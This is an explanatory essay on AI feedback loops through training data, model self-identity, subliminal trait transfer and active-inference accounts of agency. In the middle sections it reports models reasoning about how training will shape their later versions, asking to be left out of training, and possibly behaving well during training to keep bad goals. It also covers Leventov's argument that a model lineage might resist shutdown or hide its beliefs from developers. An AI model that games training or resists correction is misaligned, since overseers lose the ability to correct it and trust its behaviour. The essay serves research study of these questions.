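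Visokay and colleagues used two detectors. Open Pangram is a language model trained on labelled examples of human-written and machine-written text. Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It measures a text's surprise, or how improbable the text is under a language model, relative to a baseline that involves a second model, and treats unusually low surprise as a sign of machine writing. Surprise is also the quantity that pretraining minimises.

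Both detectors make mistakes. Very little machine-written text was on the web before 2022, so the researchers treated any flags on older pages as false alarms. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 per cent of the older English-only pages, and 28.5 per cent of those that combined English with another language. In tests on machine-written text, it caught about 72 per cent of the English examples but only 36 per cent of those in other languages. If a detector flags a share f of all pages, catches a share s of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share e of the human-written ones, the true share of machine-written pages is

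(f − e) / (s − e)

With the English-only false-alarm rate and the 72 per cent detection rate, a flagged share of 27 per cent would mean a true share of about 33 per cent. Visokay and colleagues used a more complex statistical model, which combines both detectors and lets their error rates vary with the type of page, but it corrects for errors on the same principle.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. They ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from the July 2026 snapshot of the same archive, and it flagged 10 per cent. Adjusting roughly for missed text raises this only to about 13 per cent, so something else must explain most of the difference. The detector's settings are one likely reason. According to the Pew Research Center's description of the method, it flagged only about 1 per cent of pages from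 before ChatGPT's release, so it may also have missed more of the lightly edited text. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with little text. The share of English pages with machine-written text could plausibly be from a tenth to a third, depending partly on how much editing counts.

The share is higher among new pages. In the Pew sample, over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship, although only 10 to 15 per cent of pages had a date. FlowingData (2026) reports that Dolezal and colleagues classified roughly 35 per cent of websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

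*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a 2026 study by the marketing firm Graphite, estimates that models write about half of new English articles. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors, each of which wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT. That share has been roughly flat since early 2025, but the share across the whole web could still be rising as new pages are added to older ones.

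### What reaches the training corpus

Developers discard most of what they collect from the web. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed documents that were very short, very long or highly repetitive, and deleted lines containing phrases such as "items in cart". These and similar rules removed 76 per cent of the pool. But the rules concern only the form of a text, so fluent machine-written prose can easily pass them.

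He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, provide some evidence that it does. They looked for websites consisting mostly of machine-written prose, but first removed pages that failed a quality filter designed for training data. They then scored 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and classified the site by the distribution of its scores. In tests, this method mislabelled only 0.12 per cent of human-written sites. One of the mistakes was a site that hosts the Bible, which language models predict easily because it often appears in their training data. Of the sites from the first seven months of 2026 that they could classify, 20.9 per cent were mostly machine-written, up from 2.0 per cent in late 2022. They consider this a lower bound, because Binoculars misses text from the newest models.

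Some filters may favour machine-written text. The developers of the DCLM quality classifier trained it to distinguish good examples from ordinary web pages, and the good examples included synthetic instructions and popular explanations from Reddit. *Gaperon* (2025) found that the classifier ranked questions from two standard AI benchmarks in the top 5 per cent of documents. It is a reasonable guess that the classifier also favours machine-written web pages.

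The amount of machine-written text in a corpus also depends on which websites the developer favours. Visokay and colleagues found such text on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least-connected websites, such as those of small businesses, and on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most-connected ones. The share was about 6 per cent on US government and university domains.

These studies estimate how much text came from models in general, not from any particular one. A company's next model will learn from text by many developers' models, and its own predecessor may have written only a small part of it. Outputs also take a long time to return. Common Crawl takes a snapshot about once a month, the developer then has to filter the text and train a model on it, and new generations of models came only about once a year when Kulveit and colleagues wrote.

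### How behaviour carries over

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, a May 2026 article on why AI behaviour may be hard to change, argues that today's models could shape the behaviour of much more capable ones. It calls it "direct inertia" when one model passes its behaviour to another through training data without anyone choosing that outcome. For example, companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning that led to correct answers, and train later models on it.

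Forethought points to experiments suggesting that this may pass on values as well as skills, even though the company selected the reasoning for its success. In one, a student model acquired a teacher model's intentions even though the researchers had removed every example in which the teacher acted on them. In another, a student acquired a teacher's positive attitude towards something, although a third model that could identify the thing had tried to filter out data showing that attitude.

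What people write about AI could have a similar effect. In other experiments, models trained on text about misbehaving AIs inferred that they were AIs and then behaved badly. Post-training removed most of this effect. Forethought suggests that text about "Claude" or "ChatGPT" might influence the models with those names more strongly than text about AI in general, though post-training might weaken that influence too.

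Forethought thinks that when a behaviour is narrow and easy to notice, developers can probably overcome direct inertia by training on examples of the opposite behaviour. Broad attitudes and goals might be harder to change quickly. The experiments make this plausible, but they don't show how much passes from one commercial model to the next.

The other kinds of inertia work through people instead of training data:

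- Companies may hesitate to change rules that took long negotiations to agree and that have held up over billions of conversations.
- Users get used to a model's manner, which made it hard for OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o.
- Software developers build products on the assumption that models will refuse harmful requests, and might need extra safeguards if a new model did not.
- The public may come to expect certain behaviour, such as political impartiality, and object if a company abandons it.

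In all these cases, people have adapted to one model in ways that make the next one more likely to resemble it. This is also a feedback loop, and could be a strong one, but it doesn't depend on any model minimising its prediction error.

### What has changed since 2023

| Path | What returns | Typical delay | Do weights change? | Amount | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Own text, replies, tool results | Seconds to minutes | No | Whatever fits in the context | None |
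| Task training | Scores for attempts | During or soon after an attempt | Yes | Several attempts per problem | Reward |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | Yes | Over 400 million requests a day | Reward |
| Composer in use | Users' reactions | About five hours | Yes | Billions of tokens per cycle | Reward |
| Tencent code completion | Code that programmers keep | Until the next training run | Yes | Logs from Tencent Cloud developers | The final code |
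| ChatGPT ratings | Thumbs up or down | Months | Yes | One rating per rated response | Reward |
| Synthetic data | Rewritten documents, successful reasoning | Until a later model | Yes, in the later model | About 10 trillion tokens for K2 | Mostly prediction |
| Web text | Published text from many models | About a year | Yes, in the later model | About 24 per cent of archived pages | Prediction |

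In 2023 Kulveit and colleagues wrote that the effects of a deployed model mostly didn't feed back into training. That is out of date for products like Cursor's, where each new version follows the last within hours and starts from its weights. Continuous online learning, the tightest feedback loop they expected, now exists or nearly does.

The loop's share of the training data is harder to estimate. If each Composer cycle used 5 billion tokens (an invented figure) and the cycles ran without a break, they would use nearly 9 trillion tokens a year, comparable to a pretraining corpus. But pretraining provides a correction for every token, whereas live feedback may reduce a whole exchange to a few scores. Kulveit told Filan that he expects a system to become more agent-like as more bits flow through the loop. Measured in bits, live feedback still provides far less than pretraining on the same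 number of tokens would.

Most of the fast loops also have a different objective from the one in the 2023 argument, which was about minimising prediction error. In task training and live feedback, developers use rewards to make models better at acting. If Composer steers its users, reward is the more obvious explanation, so its behaviour is weak evidence for a drive that comes from prediction alone.

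When models are trained to predict, their outputs still mostly return to them through large corpora, after long delays and heavy filtering, mixed with text from many other models. The system Dong and colleagues built is an exception and a good place to test the 2023 prediction. Researchers could hide the model's suggestions from a random group of programmers and check whether the other programmers' code moves towards what the model had originally predicted. They could then retrain one copy of the model on each group's code and see whether the difference grows.

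## Whether successive models form one agent

When a person picks up a cup, the same person acts and feels the result. But if a chatbot gives thousands of people the same bad recipe and their complaints reach the web, the model trained on those complaints will probably be a different one. Unless both models are parts of one larger agent that acted and learned, it is hard to say whose prediction error the action could have reduced.

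The agent might be any of at least four things. A conversation acts and receives results, but it ends before the slower effects arrive. A set of weights runs many conversations at once, but it stays fixed and keeps nothing from them. A lineage of models includes both the model that gave out the recipe and the model that read the complaints. A lineage together with its developer also includes the people who decide what the next model reads.

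Kulveit and colleagues say the slow loop requires successive models to be similar enough, and capable enough, to "self-identify" with one another, though they set no threshold. Recognition would matter because a model that doesn't connect its predecessor's outputs with itself learns only that some chatbot had some effect. Similarly, someone with amnesia who finds a box of their old letters and the replies can learn about their own effect on people only if they realise that they wrote the letters.

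### The internet as a memory

Roman Leventov, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has argued that a lineage can be an agent in its own right and can plan. He says planning requires a sense of time, which requires a memory of past events. A deployed model has no such memory, but a lineage can use the internet as one. News stories and forum threads record when each model came out and what people thought of it. A later model trained on them can recognise this history as its own. It then has two selves, the assistant in the present conversation and the series of assistants that its developer has released.

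The same text contains forecasts, such as that language models will transform the economy by 2030. A model that learns these forecasts forms beliefs about its lineage's future and, if its beliefs are consistent enough, about the years in between. Leventov calls this series of beliefs a plan. The model doesn't have to store the plan, because it can work it out again when it needs it to answer a question. In active inference, a system acts to make such beliefs come true. When someone asks how people will use ChatGPT in 2030, the model describes that future. Some readers come to expect it, and the answer may enter the next model's training data.

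Leventov argues that a plan can be dangerous even if it advances only one step a year. He draws on the idea from military strategy that decisions are a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and that the side with the shorter cycle has a great advantage. A lineage of models retrained every year has a cycle of about a year. Leventov says whole societies are often no faster, and that they took one to two years to reach settled beliefs about Covid.

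Leventov's argument is weakest where it moves from forecast to goal. If the training text predicted that a rival would replace ChatGPT by 2030, the same reasoning would imply that ChatGPT would help bring this about. A body keeps expecting a temperature of 37 °C even when the evidence contradicts it, whereas next year's corpus can replace this year's forecast with a different one. Leventov's lineage of models therefore needs prior preferences, which pretraining doesn't supply.

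Leventov also expected a model to defend itself if its developers asked it whether to shut the project down. ChatGPT gave a neutral reply to such a question, which he attributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the developer could override what the lineage "believed" about its future. He suspected that such training might push the belief into some part of the network where nobody would find it, though he called this wild speculation. He proposed that developers publish what each model believes about itself before they apply such training.

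A reader asked Leventov whether developers could avoid the problem by removing text about AI from the corpus. He agreed that a model with no concept of language models would have effectively no goals concerning itself. So even on his account, the lineage retains information about its past only if the developer leaves that text in the corpus. He had earlier treated the developers and the lineage as a single agent, but he separated them because he thought a lineage might act on plans its developers didn't know about.

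### Which model a model takes itself for

Leventov's argument requires a model to identify its own history correctly. In 2024 Kulveit told Filan that many models mistook themselves for ChatGPT, and two surveys have since measured how common such mistakes are.

*Some models don't identify with their official name*, a 2026 forum post, reports on 102 models that answered questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese. More than a third of them gave another model's name at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77 per cent. Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot AI model on which Cursor built Composer 2, had a rate of 39 per cent. It introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi".

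A larger survey from the same year, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, asked 190 models eight short questions in eight languages, five times each. It left out services that add hidden instructions, because those instructions might supply or mask a name. About 60 per cent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in fewer than 1 per cent of its 320 answers.

When three of the Kimi models misidentified themselves, they gave the name Claude in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, so they seem to have learned one particular identity. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88 per cent of the time but spread its answers over more than a dozen identities, so it apparently has not learned a consistent one.

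The posts suggest several causes. Soon after ChatGPT came out, it was almost the only AI assistant in training data. Later data included more assistants, so the name a model was most likely to give itself began to depend on context. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 misnamed itself only when asked in Chinese. Companies may also train their models on a rival model's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. Kimi's consistent answers fit that explanation but don't prove it.

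If Kimi did learn from Claude's outputs, it is in one respect Claude's successor, although it has a different developer and different weights. If a Kimi model read about the effects of Claude's advice, those effects might count as its own under the condition that Kulveit and colleagues set. The loop would then run through the whole population of models, not just one company's lineage.

However, the name a model gives itself is weak evidence of identity. A model that calls itself Claude may only be continuing a familiar kind of exchange, and an identity that changes with the language of the question is hardly a stable self. Both surveys asked models who they were, not whether they could recognize the effects of their own writing. The low median rate also suggests that most developers can use post-training to settle which identity a model claims, at least on the surface.

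*Who do LLMs self identify as* also raises a fifth candidate for the agent, a persona that could run on more than one set of weights. It suggests that some GPT-4o personas were highly portable, that Claude 3 Opus's character was tied to its weights, and that the persona of a model that infers "I am Claude" from its training data is probably somewhere in between. If personas spread between models, systems from rival companies might share values and fail in similar ways.

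*The Artificial Self*, another 2026 post, argues that people still have considerable influence over which identities AIs adopt, and that many design choices already shape those identities unintentionally. *Models differ in identity propensities* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model an identity in its instructions, then asked it to rate possible replacements. They expected models to favour self-descriptions that are coherent and predict what the models observe. If models differ in their preferences, as the title states, there may be no general answer to what a language model takes itself to be.

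### Traits hidden in numbers

A model can also inherit a trait from another through data that names neither model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats, and the student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning.

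Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student sharing a starting point. A toy network with two weights, a and b, both initially 1, illustrates the explanation. Its number output is a + b, while its preference for cats depends on b alone. In the teacher, b has risen to 2, so the number output is 3 instead of 2. A student that starts from the original weights and trains to produce 3 will raise a and b to 1.5 each, because both contribute equally to the error. Its b has moved halfway to the teacher's, although it trained only on numbers. In a network with a different starting point, the preference for cats might depend on a third weight, which training on numbers would not change.

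The same reasoning works for larger networks. Let the teacher differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and let J be the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. With a squared-error loss, one small training step moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that direction and the teacher's own change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the step can never take the student away from the teacher. If the student started from other weights, its J would be different and nothing would guarantee the result.

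Several experiments fit this account. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained two student models on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. One student, another copy of the Qwen model, named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the training settings. The other, a Llama model, named cats in only a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

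*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured dogs named dogs in 5.2 per cent of answers, compared with 10.1 per cent for the original Qwen model.

Skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy answered unrelated everyday questions. A student that began as the same model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, but remained far less accurate than its teacher. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as a control that learned from an ordinary teacher and scored 9.3 per cent.

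Traits can pass between models that don't share an origin, although a common origin helps a great deal. In experiments on models that had only been through pretraining, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that teacher and student didn't need the same starting weights, corpus, size or architecture, although transfer could work better in one direction than in the other. It also found that the effect doesn't depend on low-rank adapters (LoRA), the small add-on matrices that the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* gives as its cause. Ordinary prose also seems to carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do, and most published model output is prose.

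Subliminal learning passes hidden traits more easily between models with related weights, and these models can come from different developers. Composer 2 began as a copy of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so on the shared-weights account it should pick up hidden traits from that model quite easily. The K2 Team (unrelated to Kimi K2) trained its new models from scratch, so they should pick up much less from their own predecessor. Grouping models by subliminal learning would therefore put Composer 2 with Moonshot's model and separate the K2 Team's models from each other.

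Traits may also fade. If each model passed on a trait at half strength, the trait would fall to an eighth of its original strength after three generations. A trait stays steady only if each model passes on as much of it as it received, or if the developer keeps training it back in.

### Reading about how AIs behave

Models may also inherit traits from people's descriptions of AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter language models on corpora with different amounts of discussion about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions) made the models behave notably worse. Adding documents about aligned AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

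This is much better evidence than the surveys of names, because the researchers controlled what the models read and could attribute the difference to it. It suggests that a model applies descriptions of AI to itself, as Leventov's argument requires. But the documents did not record the behaviour of any predecessors of these models. The experiment therefore tests whether descriptions of AI affect a model's behaviour, but not the other half of the loop, whether a model's behaviour affects what people write about AI.

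The result also doesn't specifically support treating the lineage as the agent. If discussion of AI in general can change a model's behaviour, a scandal involving one company's chatbot could affect every developer's next model. The effect could also come from people's predictions rather than from a model's own predictive drive. People who write worried essays about AI may make the behaviour they fear more likely, even if no model has acted.

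### Reasoning about later versions

All this inheritance could happen without a model taking any interest in its successors. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of the safety organisation Apollo Research describe something closer to such an interest. While reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

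In some transcripts GLM-5.3 reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might make it more likely to misbehave later. In others it based its decision partly on what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* reports that the model sometimes reasoned this way during reinforcement learning. It sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, or asked for its outputs to be left out of training. In other cases it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

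When a model writes about what kind of agent it wants to become, it describes the later version as itself. This is the closest thing so far to the self-identification that Kulveit and colleagues require. But the later version is probably the same model further along in training rather than a separately trained successor, because reinforcement learning changes the weights in small steps.

It also reveals little about what such an agent would want. GLM-5.3 appeared to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals, but they don't present this as evidence that GLM-5.3 has such goals. The examples also don't establish that the reasoning changed any later model. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew during reinforcement learning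 out of the model's habit of reasoning about how its tests and rewards worked. If they are right, it came from training for reward and had little to do with the prediction-only drive that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Too many boundaries

Active inference might seem to offer a way to choose between the candidates, because it defines a system by its Markov blanket, which separates the inside from the outside in this sense:

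p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

Suppose that each model affects the next only through the text it leaves behind:

model 1 → text 1 → model 2 → text 2 → model 3

Text 1 and text 2 together separate model 2 from the other models, so they form a blanket around it. But text 2 alone separates model 3 from everything before it, so it is also a blanket around models 1 and 2 together. Both boundaries satisfy the equation, which gives no reason to prefer either. If the developer builds model 2 from model 1's weights, text 1 no longer separates the two models, but counting the copied weights as part of the blanket restores the boundary.

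*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, makes this kind of objection to the whole theory. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for statistical models. A variable's blanket is the set of other variables needed to predict it. Active inference researchers later used the same term for real boundaries, such as the one between an organism and its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues call the two ideas "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets", and argue that the mathematics of the first doesn't establish the second. Someone has to choose the model's variables, and that choice already reflects a view about where the system ends.

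Seth, Korbak and Tschantz replied that the two uses lie on a continuum. Their test of whether a description leads to new predictions can also be applied to boundaries. A boundary around all models with related weights does fairly well, since it helps to predict which student models will develop a preference for cats. A boundary around a single company's models helps to predict what name they will usually give themselves. Both predictions can succeed without the models inside the boundary forming an agent, just as a family tree can help to predict eye colour without the family being an agent.

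### Beliefs, preferences and choices

Wilson, Albarracin, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose criteria for agency that require more than a boundary. They hold that an agent acts on its own beliefs and desires, that its actions follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and that an observer can explain those actions by tracing them to its internal states. In active inference terms, such a system updates its beliefs, uses them and its preferences to score possible courses of action by expected free energy, and then carries out the one with the best score.

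They demonstrate the idea in a simulated maze shaped like a T. Cheese lies at one end of the crossbar and an electric shock waits at the other, with even chances as to which is where. The agent can go left, go right, or go down to a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Going left or right traps it there. Wilson and colleagues measure its control by "empowerment", the largest amount of information that its choice of action A could carry about its next observation O:

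empowerment = max I(A; O), taken over all ways of choosing A

At the start, left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Inside the trap, every action leads to the same observation, so empowerment is zero. After the agent visits the cue, all three actions have different, predictable results, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

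A toy maze is very different from a language model, and the researchers set the agent's beliefs by hand. They also point out that empowerment can mislead. An agent that strongly prefers cheese will always go to the cue and then to the cheese, so its empowerment is zero throughout if one counts only the actions it would actually take. The measure also leaves out whether anything is at stake for the agent, which matters to those who think agency requires a living body. Still, one gets clearer answers about language models from these criteria than from Markov blankets.

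During pretraining, a model fairly clearly fails the test. Its empowerment over its next observation is exactly zero, like the trapped agent's, because the next token doesn't depend on what the model predicts. The model may have something like beliefs, if its internal states track facts the text leaves unstated, but it has no fixed preferences and doesn't select a course of action.

A deployed assistant does better. If it can open any one of eight files with different contents, its choice gives it 3 bits of empowerment over what it reads next. Post-training gives it dispositions that resemble preferences, though people can remove many of them easily. When it compares two ways of fixing a bug and picks one, it does something like selecting a policy, whether or not anything in the network corresponds to expected free energy. Explaining its actions is harder. Wilson and colleagues favour systems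 that keep beliefs and preferences in labelled parts that an observer can inspect, and they contrast these with networks trained end to end. An assistant writes out some of its reasoning, but that text may not have caused the action. An assistant working on a long task may be an agent to a considerable degree while the task lasts.

A lineage of models has large empowerment in principle, because giving millions of people different answers over a year would leave different text for the next model. But empowerment describes what a system could do if it were free to choose among its actions, and nothing chooses the year's answers as a whole, since each conversation produces its own words without access to the others.

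The conversations share weights, so they tend to go the same way, which gives the lineage a consistent policy. But training selected that policy for how well it predicted text or earned reward, and no part of the lineage compared it with other policies by how each would affect the next corpus. Update-aware reasoning is the exception, because a model that reasons this way believes it has some control over its later weights. If a model reasoned similarly across many conversations about what the next model should become, and acted on that reasoning, the lineage would begin to meet the criteria.

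At present the preferences of a model lineage come mostly from its developer, who also revises them. Forethought notes that OpenAI writes its specification of model behaviour for models up to three months ahead, and that Anthropic expects its document for Claude to change in important ways. Because people plan to rewrite these preferences, they are very unlike a body's expected temperature of 37 °C. The developer also chooses the corpus, decides when to train, and can withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

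A lineage of models together with its developer easily meets the criteria for an agent, because the company has beliefs about the world, goals, and meetings in which people choose between plans and explain their reasons. But the company had all of these before it trained its first model, so including the models adds nothing unless their outputs influence the company's decisions. To some extent they already do, since models write and filter some of the next model's training data and grade answers during reinforcement learning.

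## Whether minimising surprise means seeking a predictable world

A language model's preferences, if it has any, come mostly from its developer. Kulveit told Filan that an active inference system with no preferences "would basically try to make its environment more predictable". He said it would also explore a bit to learn where its inputs come from, but that nothing in the basic theory would drive it to do anything useful for survival.

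If he is right, language models that become more like active inference agents might make the world easier to predict. Critics have long raised a similar problem with the theory's account of animals. The standard replies rely on expectations and curiosity that animals have and language models may lack.

### The dark room problem

If organisms minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark, soundproof room and stay there? Almost nothing happens in such a room, so they would rarely mispredict anything. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this problem as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*.

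Friston answers that surprise depends on the model that makes the predictions. He distinguishes the entropy of sensations, H(s), from their average surprise under a model m, H(s | m). A dark room has a low H(s) for any creature, because the sensations hardly vary. It has a low H(s | m) only for a creature whose model predicts darkness, such as some cave-dwelling animals. A creature that expects a rich, stimulating environment will find the room surprising and leave.

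Thornton thinks this makes the theory too easy to satisfy. He imagines several robot cameras at a football match that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. A pink blob appears. One robot uses only the statistics of images, in which blobs are common, so it does nothing. Another uses a model of what usually happens at football matches, identifies the blob as a pink elephant standing on the pitch, and flees. Both follow the same principle, so the difference in their behaviour must come from their models. Friston replies that evolution selects models too, and favours the one with the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark isn't convinced, because many species live in the same wood and the principle doesn't seem to identify one as the best.

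Hunger might not drive the occupant out of the dark room. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, point out, following the philosopher Colin Klein, that hunger there is very easy to predict, because it gets steadily worse until the person dies. Someone who predicts this correctly has no error to correct. Hunger produces a lasting error only in someone who keeps expecting to be fed, whatever the evidence. Yet people seem to revise such expectations, for example when they fast for religious reasons or go on hunger strike.

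Sun and Firestone compare the theory to behaviourism. B. F. Skinner tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement, and when people did things that nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, he called the behaviour self-reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that this kind of explanation would fit any behaviour at all. Sun and Firestone have the same worry about the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives this worry some support, noting that any system that optimises something can be described as minimising surprise if one treats the optimal values as its preferences.

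### Expectations that resist evidence

In their reply, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) argue that organisms make "optimistic predictions", which they hold with more confidence than the evidence warrants. The theory's term for this confidence is precision. The body's expectation of adequate glucose has high precision from birth, so it persists through a famine and keeps the animal looking for food. In a hunger striker, a political or social expectation temporarily has even higher precision. Precision can also fall. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz, then finds she isn't very good at maths, may lower her expectations until a goal has turned into an ordinary belief.

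This deals with fasting better than a list of unrevisable predictions would, because it allows one expectation to override another. But it explains behaviour only if researchers can estimate precision independently of that behaviour. Otherwise they could always say afterwards that whichever expectation guided the behaviour had the higher precision.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) add a drip and a thermostat to the room to meet all the occupant's bodily needs. They think most people would still leave. They also point out that people sometimes act to prevent what they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to keep an eye on them, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction should make them drink more. In their view, calling a prediction optimistic brings desires back into a theory that was supposed to do without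 them. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) defends Friston's original answer but also criticises the word "optimistic", because it would apply in the same sense to an animal that seeks out the dark.

The dispute is about whether these expectations explain anything or only redescribe desires. For language models, it matters more that the reply depends on them, because a system without any expectations that resist evidence could adjust to the dark room and stay there.

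### The value of finding out

The other standard reply, which doesn't depend on food or warmth, is that leaving the room may increase prediction error for a while but reduce it in the long run, because an agent that knows more about its world can predict it better (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020, *Curious Inferences*). Such an agent chooses between plans by their expected free energy, the score that combines instrumental and epistemic value. In *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024), the instrumental part, or preference term, is the average of log p(o | C), where o is an observation the plan might lead to and p(o | C) is its probability under the agent's preferences. The epistemic part, or information term, is the average divergence between the agent's beliefs about the hidden state after the observation and its beliefs before. Expected free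 energy is minus the sum of the two, so a lower score is better.

Suppose an agent can stay in a dark room, where it is certain to see darkness, or open a door and look outside. It thinks sun and rain are equally likely, and one look will settle which it is. Staying teaches it nothing. Opening the door teaches it 1 bit, the answer to an even question. Let d be the probability its preferences give to darkness, with the rest split equally between sun and rain. Then, in bits,

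staying: −log₂ d

opening the door: −log₂((1 − d)/2) − 1 = −log₂(1 − d)

| Preference for darkness, d | Staying | Opening the door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.64 | 0.03 | Door |
| 1/3 | 1.58 | 0.58 | Door |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | Stay |

An agent with d = 0.02 is like Friston's creature that expects a stimulating world, and it would leave even if it learned nothing. An agent with d = 0.8 is like a cave animal and stays, although it could learn something outside. Without the information term, the agent would stay whenever d was above a third, and the term raises that threshold to a half. Curiosity therefore changes the decision only for agents in between, such as one with d = 0.4, which leaves but would otherwise stay.

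Simulations suggest this term can matter a good deal. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), an agent had to discover a hidden rule. When its score counted information about hidden states but not information about which rule was correct, two hypotheses were still equally plausible after 32 trials.

It is less clear that minimising surprise requires the information term. Seth and colleagues write that the term arises naturally from the mathematics. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020), written by three of the same four researchers, finds that the most natural way to extend free energy into the future gives an agent that explores as little as possible. Expected free energy is this natural extension minus the expected information gain, so on this account curiosity is there "by construction". The paper also derives the same information term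 from the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants. This is a reasonable justification, but it assumes that the agent already has preferences about the future.

The question is still open. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of expected free energy. One can yield the split into preferences and information but has no rigorous justification so far, while the other is justified but doesn't yield that split. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that in a standard class of models, the information term has the same value for every plan, and so doesn't affect which one is chosen, unless the noise in the observations depends on the state of the world.

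Sun and Firestone's simpler objection is that Seth and colleagues don't specify how long the long run is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, and whether an agent minimising surprise would leave the dark room might depend on which is meant. They give the example of a terminally ill patient who takes an exciting last trip, which can hardly be meant to improve later predictions.

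### Two ways to have no preferences

Kulveit's remark was about a system without preferences, which could mean at least two things. One is that the system likes all observations equally. The preference term is then the same for every plan, so only information affects its choice, as *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proves. In the example, this system opens the door. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference: demystified and compared*, found similar behaviour in a simulated grid of frozen tiles and holes. With no reward to pursue, their agent explored to improve its model of the grid, which is nearly the opposite of seeking a predictable world.

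The other possibility is that the system has no preferences apart from its own predictions. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019), by the psychologist Samuel Gershman, works out this case. If the agent's inferences are exact,

expected free energy = entropy of the expected observations − information gain

Staying in the dark room scores 0 − 0 = 0. Opening the door scores 1 − 1 = 0, because the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about the view and learns 1 bit by seeing it. Watching a television that flickers between black and white at random scores 1 − 0 = 1, because the agent can't predict the flicker and learns nothing from it. The agent is therefore indifferent between the dark room and the door, and prefers either to the television.

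In general, this score is the uncertainty about an observation that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. It can't fall below zero, so no plan can score lower than staying in the dark room. If the view showed the right weather only nine times in ten, opening the door would score about 0.47, and the agent would stay in the room. Such an agent is close to Kulveit's description of a system that explores a bit and otherwise tries to make its surroundings predictable, though it has a reason to remove noise and none to avoid an informative surprise.

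An agent can also start without preferences and learn them. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) built agents that came to prefer states they had often visited. In an unchanging grid, the agents settled into a small area. When the layout kept changing, they never became sure of their preferences and kept exploring. Such an agent can learn to prefer outcomes that are bad for it, as in the 2019 simulations, where it could come to prefer falling into holes.

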